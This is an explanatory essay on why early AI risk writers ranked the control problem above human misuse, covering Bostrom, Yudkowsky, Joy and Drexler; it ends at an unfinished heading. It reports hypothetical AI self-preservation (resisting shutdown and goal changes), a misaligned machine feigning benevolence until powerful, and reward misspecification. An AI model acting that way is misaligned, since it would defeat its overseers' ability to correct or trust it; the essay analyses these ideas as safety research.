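# Why early AI risk writing put the control problem ahead of human misuse

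## What do misuse and the control problem mean?

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have long distinguished two ways a very capable system could do great damage. The first is misuse, in which a person uses the system to hurt others. The second is the control problem, in which the system's makers fail to give it the aims they intended and it does harm nobody asked for. From about 2001 to 2015, the field's founders considered the control problem the greater danger. The most influential were Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute in California, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They were writing about machines that did not exist, and they based their ranking on a few ideas about what such machines would be like.

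### One epidemic, four histories

Suppose a company builds an AI system that designs viruses, so that vaccine researchers can prepare for strains that have not yet appeared. An engineered virus gets out and kills a great many people. Quite different histories could lie behind the same epidemic:

- A customer who wants to kill people asks the system for a more contagious strain, gets it and releases it. This is misuse: harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about.
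- The system labels a dangerous design as harmless because of a flaw in its data, and a technician grows the virus without proper precautions. This is an accident. Nobody meant harm, and the system was not working towards anything its makers would have objected to.
- The company trained the system to maximise the number of outbreaks that its vaccines stop. More outbreaks mean a higher score, so the system slips dangerous changes into designs that it reports as safe. This is misalignment: an AI system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend.
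- Several companies sell such tools. Each knows that its safety screening is weak and would gladly spend another year on it, but whoever waits loses the market. They all launch early, and a lethal design gets through. This is structural risk: harm from the way AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single wrongdoer or malfunction behind it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses nearly the same four headings, with "mistakes" in place of "accidents". *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) had already proposed the category of structural risk. In the DeepMind paper, a risk is structural if neither changing one person's behaviour nor fixing one system would have prevented the harm. The race to market meets this test because if one company holds back, the others launch anyway.

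These categories overlap, as Shah and colleagues point out. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The murderous customer may have got the strain only because competition had weakened the screening.

Definitions of misuse also differ in whose intentions count. Shah and colleagues define misuse as something a user does against the developer's wishes. That suits a company thinking about its customers, but it leaves out developers who mean harm. A discussion of superintelligence has to consider them, including a developer who wants to use the machine to rule the world. The broader definition given above includes them.

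Official bodies have not settled on one way to sort AI risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They place loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability, so the mislabelled virus and the scheming virus designer fall in the same chapter. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort risks by how powerful the AI is and who is acting. Their example of terrorism with today's narrow systems is AI in dangerous biotechnology. For much more powerful machines they have a separate column, "AI aligned with malevolent humans". The change of label matters because a human with a weak tool does most of the work, while a malicious owner of a very powerful system has to get the system to work for him.

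### The control problem

The control problem is how to make an AI system act as its makers intend when it is more capable than they are. Loss of control, now the usual term in policy documents, means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control. If the virus designer's engineers notice the odd changes and switch it off, they have kept control of a misaligned system.

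Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* describes the control problem plainly: AI may become "incredibly good at achieving something other than what we" want. Competence makes this worse because a very good planner with the wrong goal achieves it, while a poor one just wastes time and electricity.

Solving the control problem does not by itself make a machine good. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call a system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A tyrant's perfectly obedient machine would count as aligned in this sense. They separate the technical question of how to give an AI certain goals from the ethical question of which goals it should have. Yudkowsky's own term, Friendly AI, sets a higher standard because it means an advanced AI whose own goals are reliably good for people.

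Friendly AI was the main project of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) describes how the institute did research, ran conferences and hoped to seed research programmes that it was too small to carry out alone. The aim was AI with benevolent motives that would stay stable while the AI improved itself. At Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom presented several of the same concerns as academic philosophy. The two groups read and cited each other constantly, which is one reason the early literature can look like the work of a single school.

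### The machine they had in mind

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking, from physics to persuasion. Both institutes expected that one might arrive through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability as AI systems improve AI systems. The phrase comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, dated to 1965 by most later writers) that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. Its successors would be better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

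Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That proviso already contains the control problem, but people often leave it out when they quote him. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, for example, ends the quotation just before it.

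Good's argument shows that improvement could feed on itself. It does not show that improvement would be fast. Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing pressures: each advance makes AI better at finding further advances, but the easy advances come first and later ones cost more. Economists have a simple way to write this down, which Shah and colleagues use in their own discussion of the question:

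$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of the software, $I$ is the research effort, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If the software does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, better software amounts to more research effort, so $I$ grows in proportion to $A$ and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, each improvement speeds up the next and there is an explosion, but if it is smaller, progress continues and slows down. Shah and colleagues find the evidence on the two exponents mixed, though compatible with an explosion. The early writers had no such estimates. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued from more general considerations, for instance that there might be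 a glut of cheap hardware by the time someone wrote the right software, and that humans are probably close to the dumbest species that could build a civilisation. They concluded that a system could pass from roughly human ability to superintelligence before researchers and policymakers had safety measures ready.

What would such a machine do? Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, answered with two theses.

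The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals, which can serve any purpose. A superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island, or about making paperclips. But Bostrom allows that a very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

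A natural objection is that a truly intelligent being would see what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom can answer this without denying that there are moral truths, or even that a fully rational agent would be moved by them. His orthogonality thesis needs only the possibility of a machine that is superb at planning but lacks whatever else full rationality requires. The thesis is about which machines could exist and doesn't predict which ones engineers will build. The alarm comes from his further claim that a simple goal, such as computing the digits of pi, is probably easier to put into a machine than human values are.

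His other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that most goals favour the same intermediate steps. Whatever an agent is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it

- continues to exist, and so avoids shutdown;
- keeps its present goals, since a version of itself with other goals would not pursue these;
- becomes more intelligent;
- has better technology;
- controls more resources.

A machine whose goal is to count sand has a reason to stop its owners from switching it off, because it can't count sand while it is off. It can have such reasons without a survival instinct or a lust for power. Bostrom added qualifications that later summaries tend to omit. An agent among rivals of similar strength may lose more than it gains by expanding, and an agent that needs partners may have good reason to change its goals to win their trust.

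Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond to two objections to the thesis. The first, from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, is that extreme accumulation of power may not serve most goals better than moderate accumulation, because seizing control of the world has drawbacks too and working directly on the task may achieve more. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a machine far superior to humanity, and that many goals are open-ended, so more resources always help. The second objection is that real AI systems may not pursue any single goal consistently, and may instead act on a collection of habits acquired in training. They answer that a system worth calling generally intelligent would be able to plan, and could therefore work out that power is useful even if its goals are inconsistent.

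Both replies are reasonable, but the answer to Sharadin works only because the machine is so much stronger than everyone else. For a system of roughly human ability, in a world full of other people and other systems, the case for trying to seize power is much weaker. The argument therefore needs an intelligence explosion or some other route to overwhelming superiority. Without one, instrumental convergence describes a worrying tendency but is not enough to predict catastrophe.

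In this chain of reasoning, a well-meaning team that makes a mistake about goals is enough, and nobody has to be malicious. Bostrom remarks that if designers can reliably set a machine's goals, then knowing who will build it and what they want helps predict what it will do. A would-be dictator among the designers therefore matters a great deal in that case, but much less if nobody can set the goals.

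### Four ways of coming second

To call misuse a secondary risk can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

Putting the control problem ahead of misuse can mean judging misuse less probable. Shah and colleagues make a similar judgement about accidents, expecting severe harm from an AI's honest mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment. Incident records are relevant to such claims, though they are better evidence about today's systems than about a machine nobody has built.

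Putting the control problem ahead of misuse can mean that misuse is less severe. An attack with an engineered virus might kill millions and still leave survivors who rebuild, whereas a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human survival might leave no one. The more probable risk can also be the less severe one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists misuse and crime among the most pressing current concerns because the harm is already happening. It puts loss of control among the catastrophic risks, whose consequences could reach much further but whose triggers remain poorly understood. Someone could accept both judgements and still not know which risk is greater.

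A risk can also come second because it arises only after another problem is solved. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a catastrophe through misuse of a vastly capable AI depends on that AI being aligned at least well enough to carry out its owner's plans. A dictator could not use an AI that nobody can control. Misuse is then the later problem, but it may be no smaller. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard both risks as severe, and think that success with alignment may well make misuse more dangerous. The dependence also weakens as the AI gets less powerful. A terrorist who wants a recipe from a chatbot needs only one useful answer, so the chatbot does not have to be reliably obedient.

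Finally, misuse may come second because other people already deal with it. Police forces, armies and arms-control bodies have long experience with malicious humans, and a small institute might sensibly leave that work to them without thinking it unimportant. Shah and colleagues set accidents aside partly because ordinary safety engineering already reduces them. They also leave out structural risks, which an AI developer is badly placed to fix and which often need new norms or institutions. That omission is less reassuring, because leaving a risk to others works only if someone is actually addressing it.

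Writers rarely say which kind of ranking they mean. The Scientific American article dismisses the Hollywood story of spontaneously evil machines and turns to "the real problem", a phrase that could be a claim about likelihood, stakes or where attention ought to go. The early texts on AI risk vary in the same way. Some of their arguments concern how bad the outcome would be and others concern what has to come first, and an objection can defeat one kind of argument without affecting the other. A reader therefore has to identify which kind of ranking a text offers before judging whether it was right.

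## What did writers on dangerous technology fear around 2000?

When Yudkowsky and Bostrom began writing about AI, people who worried about human extinction mostly feared nanotechnology, meaning machines assembled atom by atom, some of them able to copy themselves. They also feared engineered viruses, and they often pictured a terrorist or a hostile state as the one responsible. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among the ways humanity might die out, and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. AI became the priority through an argument about the order in which dangerous technologies should arrive, which a reader could accept without thinking AI was the most likely cause of extinction.

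### Machines that copy themselves

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described both the promise and the danger of nanotechnology. He imagined assemblers, molecular machines that could build almost any object from its atoms, including other assemblers. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nanotechnologists came to call this the grey goo problem, and the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted Drexler's warning in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

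Repeated doubling explains why it would take only days. Suppose a replicator weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and copies itself once an hour. After 100 hours there are $2^{100}$ of them, with a total mass of

$$2^{100} \times 10^{-12}\ \text{g} \approx 10^{18}\ \text{g}$$

That is about a trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of everything alive on Earth. The calculation leaves out food, energy and waste heat, which would all slow a real replicator down, but it shows why a single escape seemed enough to cause a catastrophe. The result is the same whether a careless technician or a murderer releases the first replicator.

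Drexler had both accidents and deliberate misuse in mind. He proposed an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, to destroy dangerous replicators wherever they came from. But *Unbounding the Future*, a later book he co-wrote, suggests that accidents are manageable and calls the abuse of new capabilities a "far greater problem".

In Bostrom's version of the argument, engineers can avoid self-replication altogether, or they can make replicators depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, keep them in sealed containers, or design them so that nearly any mutation stops them working. A responsible laboratory would take these precautions, but someone who wanted to destroy the biosphere would not. By 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, were arguing that a runaway replicator could come only from deliberate and difficult engineering,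 and that talk of grey goo distracted people from abuse of the technology.

Writers feared states as well as terrorists. In a paper in the Foresight Institute's archives, Mark Gubrud feared that countries armed with nanotechnology and still relying on their own military strength would end up in another world war. Bostrom describes two reasons to expect this. Each rival would do best to arm as fast as it could and, in a crisis, to strike first. He also doubts that foreseeing an arms race would prevent it, since people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway.

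### Joy's essay and the reply to it

Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had helped to write the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so readers could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of computers. His essay, published in *Wired* in April 2000, quotes a passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage describes two possible outcomes if machines come to do everything better than people. The machines might make all the decisions, and people might depend on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. Or a tiny elite might keep control of the machines and, no longer needing anybody's labour, be free to exterminate everyone else.

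Joy then reveals that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. The passage divides the future into two branches, much as later writers would. In the first, people lose control without any rebellion by the machines, because they drift into dependence one sensible decision at a time. This is closer to structural risk than to a machine with the wrong goals. The second branch is misuse on the largest scale.

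Joy's own argument starts from a comparison with twentieth-century weapons. Nuclear bombs needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither rare materials nor large facilities. Companies would develop them for profit, the knowledge would spread, and that knowledge alone would allow a small group or even one person to cause what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication would multiply the damage because a replicator, unlike a bomb, would keep making copies of itself.

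Joy took his example from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively. Joy remarked that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. He expected nanotechnology to also allow weapons that would strike only a single region or a genetically distinct group, so the fear of dying in their own attack would no longer deter attackers.

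Joy may not have feared malicious people most, although the phrase about mass destruction suggests he did. At the time, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* described his main concern as destructive self-replication and found him particularly worried about robots escaping human control. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) likewise thought he was less afraid of technology in malicious hands than of technology "out of hand altogether". The essay supports both readings. Joy says the most dangerous feature of the new technologies is that they put both accidents and abuses within reach of individuals, and he notes that grey goo could start with a simple laboratory accident. Misuse was therefore prominent in this literature but not always the main fear. Drexler's later work and Bostrom's list put it first, while Joy most feared anything that copies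 itself, whoever starts it.

Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected Drexler's shield, an immune system for the whole biosphere, because it might develop an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere itself. He cited as precedent the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the 1972 and 1993 conventions on biological and chemical weapons.

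The ban on germ weapons is a weaker precedent than Joy suggests. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention but continued to run an enormous secret programme. Germ weapons also had no commercial market, whereas genetics and robotics had a very large one, and Joy admits that their civilian and military uses were harder to separate than those of nuclear technology. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, an ethical code for scientists and engineers, and whistleblowers willing to speak out even if they suffered for it. The Register criticized the inspection scheme as impractical.

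John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote about how societies take up new technology, objected to the forecasting behind these fears. They accuse Joy of tunnel vision for projecting a technology's path from the laboratory into the distant future while leaving out everything that might resist it. They cite R. M. Langer, a physicist who in 1940 promised household nuclear power and a typewriter-sized reactor for the car. As late as 1974, experts predicted that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, but it had only about 100. Genetically modified food had seemed just as unstoppable until protesters, regulators and shoppers resisted it. One firm earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize was found where it was not allowed.

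Brown and Duguid also dispute the calculations behind fears of runaway replication. Population grew about sixfold by 2000 and food production kept up, whereas Malthus had expected population to multiply 256 times and food production only ninefold. They argue that every replicator depends on its surroundings for what it needs. A virus that kills too efficiently runs out of hosts, and artificial replicators would at first survive only in carefully controlled conditions. People can change those surroundings, as they did with sanitation and quarantine, and the network that spreads a computer virus also distributes the cure. They add that exaggeration harms people too, since Malthus's forecasts helped to justify the repressive Poor Laws.

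This argument is persuasive about accidents, because something that leaks from a laboratory will probably be fragile and other laboratories will be watching. It is less persuasive about deliberate attacks. Natural selection may favour viruses that spare their hosts, but a designer has no such constraint. Bostrom describes an engineered virus that kills most of the people it infects, but only after a long delay, so that it spreads before anyone notices. Brown and Duguid concede that malicious people could do savage damage. They claim that the step from there to the destruction of society as a whole is enormous, which is compatible with a great deal of misuse.

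Sceptics were most dismissive about robots. When organisers asked experts at a robotics conference in 2000 to rate, from zero to five, the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, their collective answer was zero. Brown and Duguid also ruled this out, partly because machines could not hold a real conversation or learn in any significant way. Those reasons look weak now, but they were ordinary expert opinion at the time, and they help explain why writers in 2000 had more to prove when they tried to alarm people about AI than about viruses.

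### Bostrom's list

Bostrom's 2002 paper introduced the term "existential risk" for a risk that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorted such disasters into four kinds. He called sudden extinctions "bangs" and listed them roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. He argued that we may be living in a computer simulation, and the third bang on his list is its operators turning it off.

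| Place | Scenario | How it would start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Malice, or war between states |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | War, by choice or by accident |
| 3 | Our simulation gets shut down | A decision by whoever runs it |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | A mistake by its makers |
| 5 | Genetically engineered pathogen | Malice, possibly an accident |
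| 6 | Grey goo | An accident |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | Unknown |
| 8 | Physics disasters | An experiment with unexpected results |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | Nature |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | Nature |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | A side effect of greenhouse gases |

Bostrom says he means the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm assertion, so it would be a mistake to make much of the gap between fourth and fifth place.

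The list also combines likelihood with deadliness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a terrible engineered plague has a 30% chance of occurring and a 1% chance of killing everyone if it does. It contributes 0.3% to the risk of extinction. A superintelligence with a 5% chance of going wrong and a 50% chance of leaving no survivors if it does contributes 2.5%. A writer could therefore think the plague six times as likely as the rogue superintelligence and still list it lower. Bostrom ranked the pathogen fifth, but we can't infer from that how often he expected people to use one.

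Bostrom listed deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first because he thought a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it. The weapon would therefore exist for a while before the defence did, and an attacker would need no radioactive isotopes or conspicuous factories to make it. He included biological agents for similar reasons. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had recently produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones, and the results soon appeared in the open literature.

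The AI entry is different because nobody in it intends harm. The makers of the first superintelligence give it a goal that leads it to destroy humanity, perhaps by treating a means as an end in itself. For example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as a greater risk than an accident, but for AI he listed only an accident. This is probably because he could name several ways to stop a nanobot from getting out of control, so his main concern was people who would ignore those precautions. He had no comparable precautions for superintelligence, so even well-meaning builders might fail to make it safe.

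Malicious or domineering people do appear alongside superintelligence elsewhere in the paper, among what Bostrom calls shrieks, futures in which an advanced civilisation exists but achieves only a sliver of what would have been possible and desirable. In the first shriek on his list, a person whose mind has moved to a computer becomes vastly more intelligent than everyone else and prevents others from following. In the second, a flawed superintelligence takes over and carries out its faulty goals. The third is a repressive world government, which, Bostrom writes, a small group could establish if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. The world might then reflect only the "idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers".

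By 2002, Bostrom had seen that people might seize a superintelligence and use it for their own ends. He placed this case among the "shrieks", which he considered substantially probable, and not among the "bangs", his extinction scenarios, because a successful seizure would most naturally lead to a tyranny with survivors. Anyone who reads only the bangs will therefore conclude that he overlooked misuse of AI.

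### Which technology should come first?

Bostrom's paper was already circulating in 2001, when Yudkowsky cited it in a book-length proposal for building Friendly AI. Yudkowsky noted that the paper placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven dangers, and he didn't dispute the ranking. He thought AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but called that logically irrelevant. He set his priorities by asking which success would help more with the other danger. He thought safe AI could help people handle nanotechnology much more than safe nanotechnology could help make AI safe, so he concluded that Friendly AI was the best challenge to confront first.

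Two invented hazards show how much this could matter. Let AI and nanotechnology each carry a 20% chance of catastrophe when they arrive, and suppose that a safe AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology entirely. If AI comes first, the total risk is 20%, since whoever survives AI has nothing more to fear. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the risk is

$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36$$

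or 36%. Neither technology is more dangerous than the other in this example. The 16 points come from the order alone.

The help need not be complete. Write $a$ for the risk from AI and $n$ for the risk from nanotechnology, $r$ for the share of nanotechnology's risk that a safe AI removes, and $s$ for the share of AI's risk that safe nanotechnology removes. Then

$$\text{AI first: } a + (1-a)(1-r)\,n$$

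$$\text{nanotechnology first: } n + (1-n)(1-s)\,a$$

When both hazards are 20%, developing AI first lowers the total risk by $0.16\,(r-s)$, where $r$ is the share of nanotechnology's danger that a safe AI removes and $s$ is the share of AI's danger that safe nanotechnology removes. The safer order therefore depends only on which technology helps more with the other, as Yudkowsky argued. If a safe AI removes only half of the danger from nanotechnology, and nanotechnology removes none of the danger from AI, the total risk is 28% with AI first and 36% with nanotechnology first.

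Bostrom made nearly the same case in his recommendations. He wanted governments and researchers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development, and he counted superintelligence among those worth speeding up. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period when nanotechnological weapons exist without adequate defences. Nanotechnology, in his view, would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. But he thought it might be better to develop nanotechnology first if the safest route to superintelligence is copying human minds into computers, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

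Yudkowsky also used this argument to answer Joy. He wrote that relinquishment assumes a unified "us", which humanity is not. If the United States and most other countries banned AI, computers would keep getting cheaper until governments that ignored the ban could build it, then factions, and eventually a lone programmer. Cheaper computing makes AI easier to build but does not obviously make it easier to make safe. He therefore thought that delay would make matters worse, and that a ban would leave the work to the people least likely to take precautions.

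He thought people panic when every existential risk looks equally unacceptable. They may reject a plan that carries a 20% risk in favor of one with a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk and a supposed 5% chance of escaping all danger. The second plan's overall risk is 85.5%.

But putting AI first could be dangerous if it means hurrying. In the example, developing AI first stops being the safer order once haste raises the risk from AI above 36%. That threshold falls to about 29% if a safe AI would remove only half of the other danger. The order argument therefore supports building safe AI early, but not rushing to build AI in the hope that it will be safe. Yudkowsky did not expect much conflict between speed and safety, because he predicted that making an AI friendly would take far less programming effort than creating it. He based that prediction on his own theory and had no working system to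 check it against.

For AI to be "safe", its makers must also not misuse it, so technical control alone is not enough to secure the benefit. Suppose that in a tenth of the cases where the makers succeed in controlling their machine, they use it to ruin everyone else's future. The risk from developing AI first then rises from 20% to 28%. This does not reverse the preferred order, because the same people could seize the machine if it came second.

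### Could one safe system police all the others?

The most favourable figures depend on a safe AI removing every other danger. Yudkowsky described a machine that might do this, and called it a Sysop, after the system operators who run computer networks. It would be a kind of operating system for all of inhabited space, mostly unnoticed, and would step in when someone tried to build a weapon or torture another mind.

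He also described a much weaker version, in which friendly AIs of roughly human ability take jobs in the existing economy. A friendly AI employed as a nanotechnologist would work eagerly on defences and refuse to design weapons. That would help, but terrorists could look elsewhere for a designer. In an aside, he described an AI that objects to a task and tells the customer to buy a "tool-level AI" instead.

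The weaker version gives a modest value of $r$, and the Sysop gives a value close to 1. Bostrom's claim falls between them, because somebody could still attack during a shorter period of vulnerability. The case for developing AI first holds even if $r$ is modest, provided that haste adds little to the risk. The stronger hope, that people could stop worrying about misuse of every other technology, requires something like the Sysop.

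Joy's objection to Drexler's shield applies even more strongly here, since a system able to stop every dangerous replicator on Earth could do as much damage as the replicators. Yudkowsky replied that a shield has no conscience and an AI could have one. He argued that a tool nobody could misuse would have to understand its own purpose, and would then no longer be a tool. This is a serious answer to misuse, but it depends entirely on getting the conscience right. If the programmers get it wrong, they will have built the badly programmed superintelligence that is fourth on Bostrom's list and given it police powers.

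Even a guardian that worked might not be desirable. Bostrom's list of disasters that would permanently stunt humanity includes a misguided world government that uses advanced surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow. A guardian would need much the same surveillance. Bostrom did not regard central power as bad in itself, because he thought a single supreme authority could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence with many independent communities living under it. Yudkowsky treated the Sysop as a forecast of what a good AI would choose. If no single entity could be trusted with so much power, he expected a friendly AI to recognise this and leave power divided. This would let the AI decide a political question that people might reasonably want to settle before they switch it on.

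Gubrud had suggested that states share the policing through arms control, inspections, limited armed forces and collective security. In his paper for the Foresight Institute, he admitted that this would take unprecedented cooperation and would be liable to collapse if countries kept threatening one another. That difficulty is the best argument for a guardian, but it is not evidence that anyone could build one.

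Bostrom also supported work on other dangers before superintelligence arrived. He recommended research on vaccines and antiviral drugs, better monitoring of epidemics, stockpiles of antidotes and rehearsals for emergency quarantine. He thought a larger share of defence budgets would probably be well spent on such work.

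## Why was indifference thought deadlier than malice?

In the AI disaster on Bostrom's 2002 list, nobody wants anybody dead. Over the following decade he, Yudkowsky and a few others turned that single entry into a general argument:

- Most goals that a machine could have give no weight to human welfare.
- A very capable machine can pursue almost any goal better with more energy, matter and computing power, and people need the same supplies to live.
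- If the machine is far more capable than people, it wins the competition for them.
- Builders who fail to give such a machine a goal that includes human welfare may therefore cause human extinction, however kind they are and without any hostility on the machine's part.

Malicious people usually want something that requires survivors. A tyrant needs subjects, and a blackmailer needs someone who can pay. A machine that is indifferent to people has no reason to leave any alive, so these writers thought indifference could be deadlier. They also thought it was a more likely cause of extinction. Yudkowsky begins *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008, in draft by 2006) by observing that few people would knowingly press a button that destroys the world. He worried more about someone pressing it while confident that it did something else.

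### Paperclips

The best-known example comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper first describes a machine whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, to show that a superintelligence could have an arbitrary goal. It later uses the same machine as an example of failure. A well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

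Programmers fix ordinary bugs after they find them, but a superintelligent machine would have a reason to stop them from fixing a mistaken goal, since it would still be pursuing that goal. Bostrom presents this tendency to keep a goal as good news, because a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. Yudkowsky and colleagues make the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. But by the same reasoning, the paperclip machine would keep making paperclips, and by then its builders may be too weak to overrule it, so their good intentions can help mainly while they are choosing the goal.

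Bostrom did consider selfish builders. He names two ways a superintelligence might end up without goodwill towards humanity in general. The first is that its creators decide to make it serve only a select group, and the second is that a well-meaning team makes a mistake. The selfish creators never became as famous as the paperclips. He also mentions a less obvious failure, in which the machine brings about a world that people today might call desirable but which has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

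Hardly any of the endless possible goals a machine could have involve human welfare, but this is weak evidence that the machines people build will have goals that leave people out, because engineers do not choose designs at random. Yudkowsky encourages readers to infer likelihood from the number of possibilities when he describes an enormous map of possible minds with all of humanity inside one tiny circle. He writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

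Yudkowsky used the map to show that builders have a small target to hit and are unlikely to hit it without understanding exactly what they are doing. He did not rest his case on the count, and he warned against predicting what "AIs" in general will do. He called one version of this mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could make a cheesecake the size of a city, but that does not mean it would want to. His examples of the fallacy include the argument that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity and therefore would.

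### Two ways for well-meaning builders to fail

Yudkowsky sorts failed attempts at Friendly AI into two overlapping kinds. In a technical failure, the code does not work the way its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, the builders try to build the wrong thing, so humanity would not benefit even if they succeeded.

Yudkowsky's example of a philosophical failure is an AI that its makers program to bring about communism. He writes that the first communists were idealists who expected workers to be happier and had not seen what happened in Soviet Russia. He says that libertarianism, or anyone's favourite political system, would work equally well as the example. The programmers want people to flourish, but they program the AI to pursue one particular means to that end. The AI would therefore keep pursuing that system even if it learned that the system did not work, whereas an AI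 that aimed at flourishing could abandon it.

To illustrate technical failure, he tells a story about the US Army that he admits may be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network correctly classified another 100 photographs that were not used in training. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, however, the network did no better than chance. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the forest pictures on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers had tested it carefully, but their test photographs had the same flaw as the training photographs.

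Yudkowsky saw the same danger in a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. A weak machine of this kind can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one might get far more of whatever its recogniser counts as a smile by covering the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. The machine would seem to work throughout its development and go wrong only after it had become cleverer than its programmers.

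In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one specific algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Hibbard meant it as a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. He also thought Yudkowsky's example was inconsistent, because it supposes a machine with enormous general intelligence that fails absurdly at recognising people.

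That is a good objection to the smiling faces example, but it is weaker against the general worry. The machine might know the difference between a person and a picture and still pursue whatever its recogniser rewards. Yudkowsky gives much the same answer to readers who feel that a clever AI would realise what its makers had meant. The AI is the code itself, not a separate reader checking it, so it will correct its makers' mistakes only if they have managed to write code that gives it that goal.

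Yudkowsky and colleagues added in 2010 that a machine might conceal the problem. An AI with the wrong goal could do best by imitating benevolence until it was powerful, because its makers might otherwise destroy it before it achieved that goal. They also described how AIs could become indifferent to humans without any mistake in programming their goals. If AIs develop under evolutionary pressure, those that spend resources on copying themselves will outnumber those that spend them on supporting humans.

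So builders cannot infer from their good intentions, or from a machine passing a test, that they have built what they intended. The argument is most convincing if a machine goes quickly from weak to unstoppable. If progress is slow, builders can learn from many intermediate machines that go wrong in less harmful ways, although a machine good at imitating benevolence would make some of that evidence unreliable.

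### Why would a chess robot need money?

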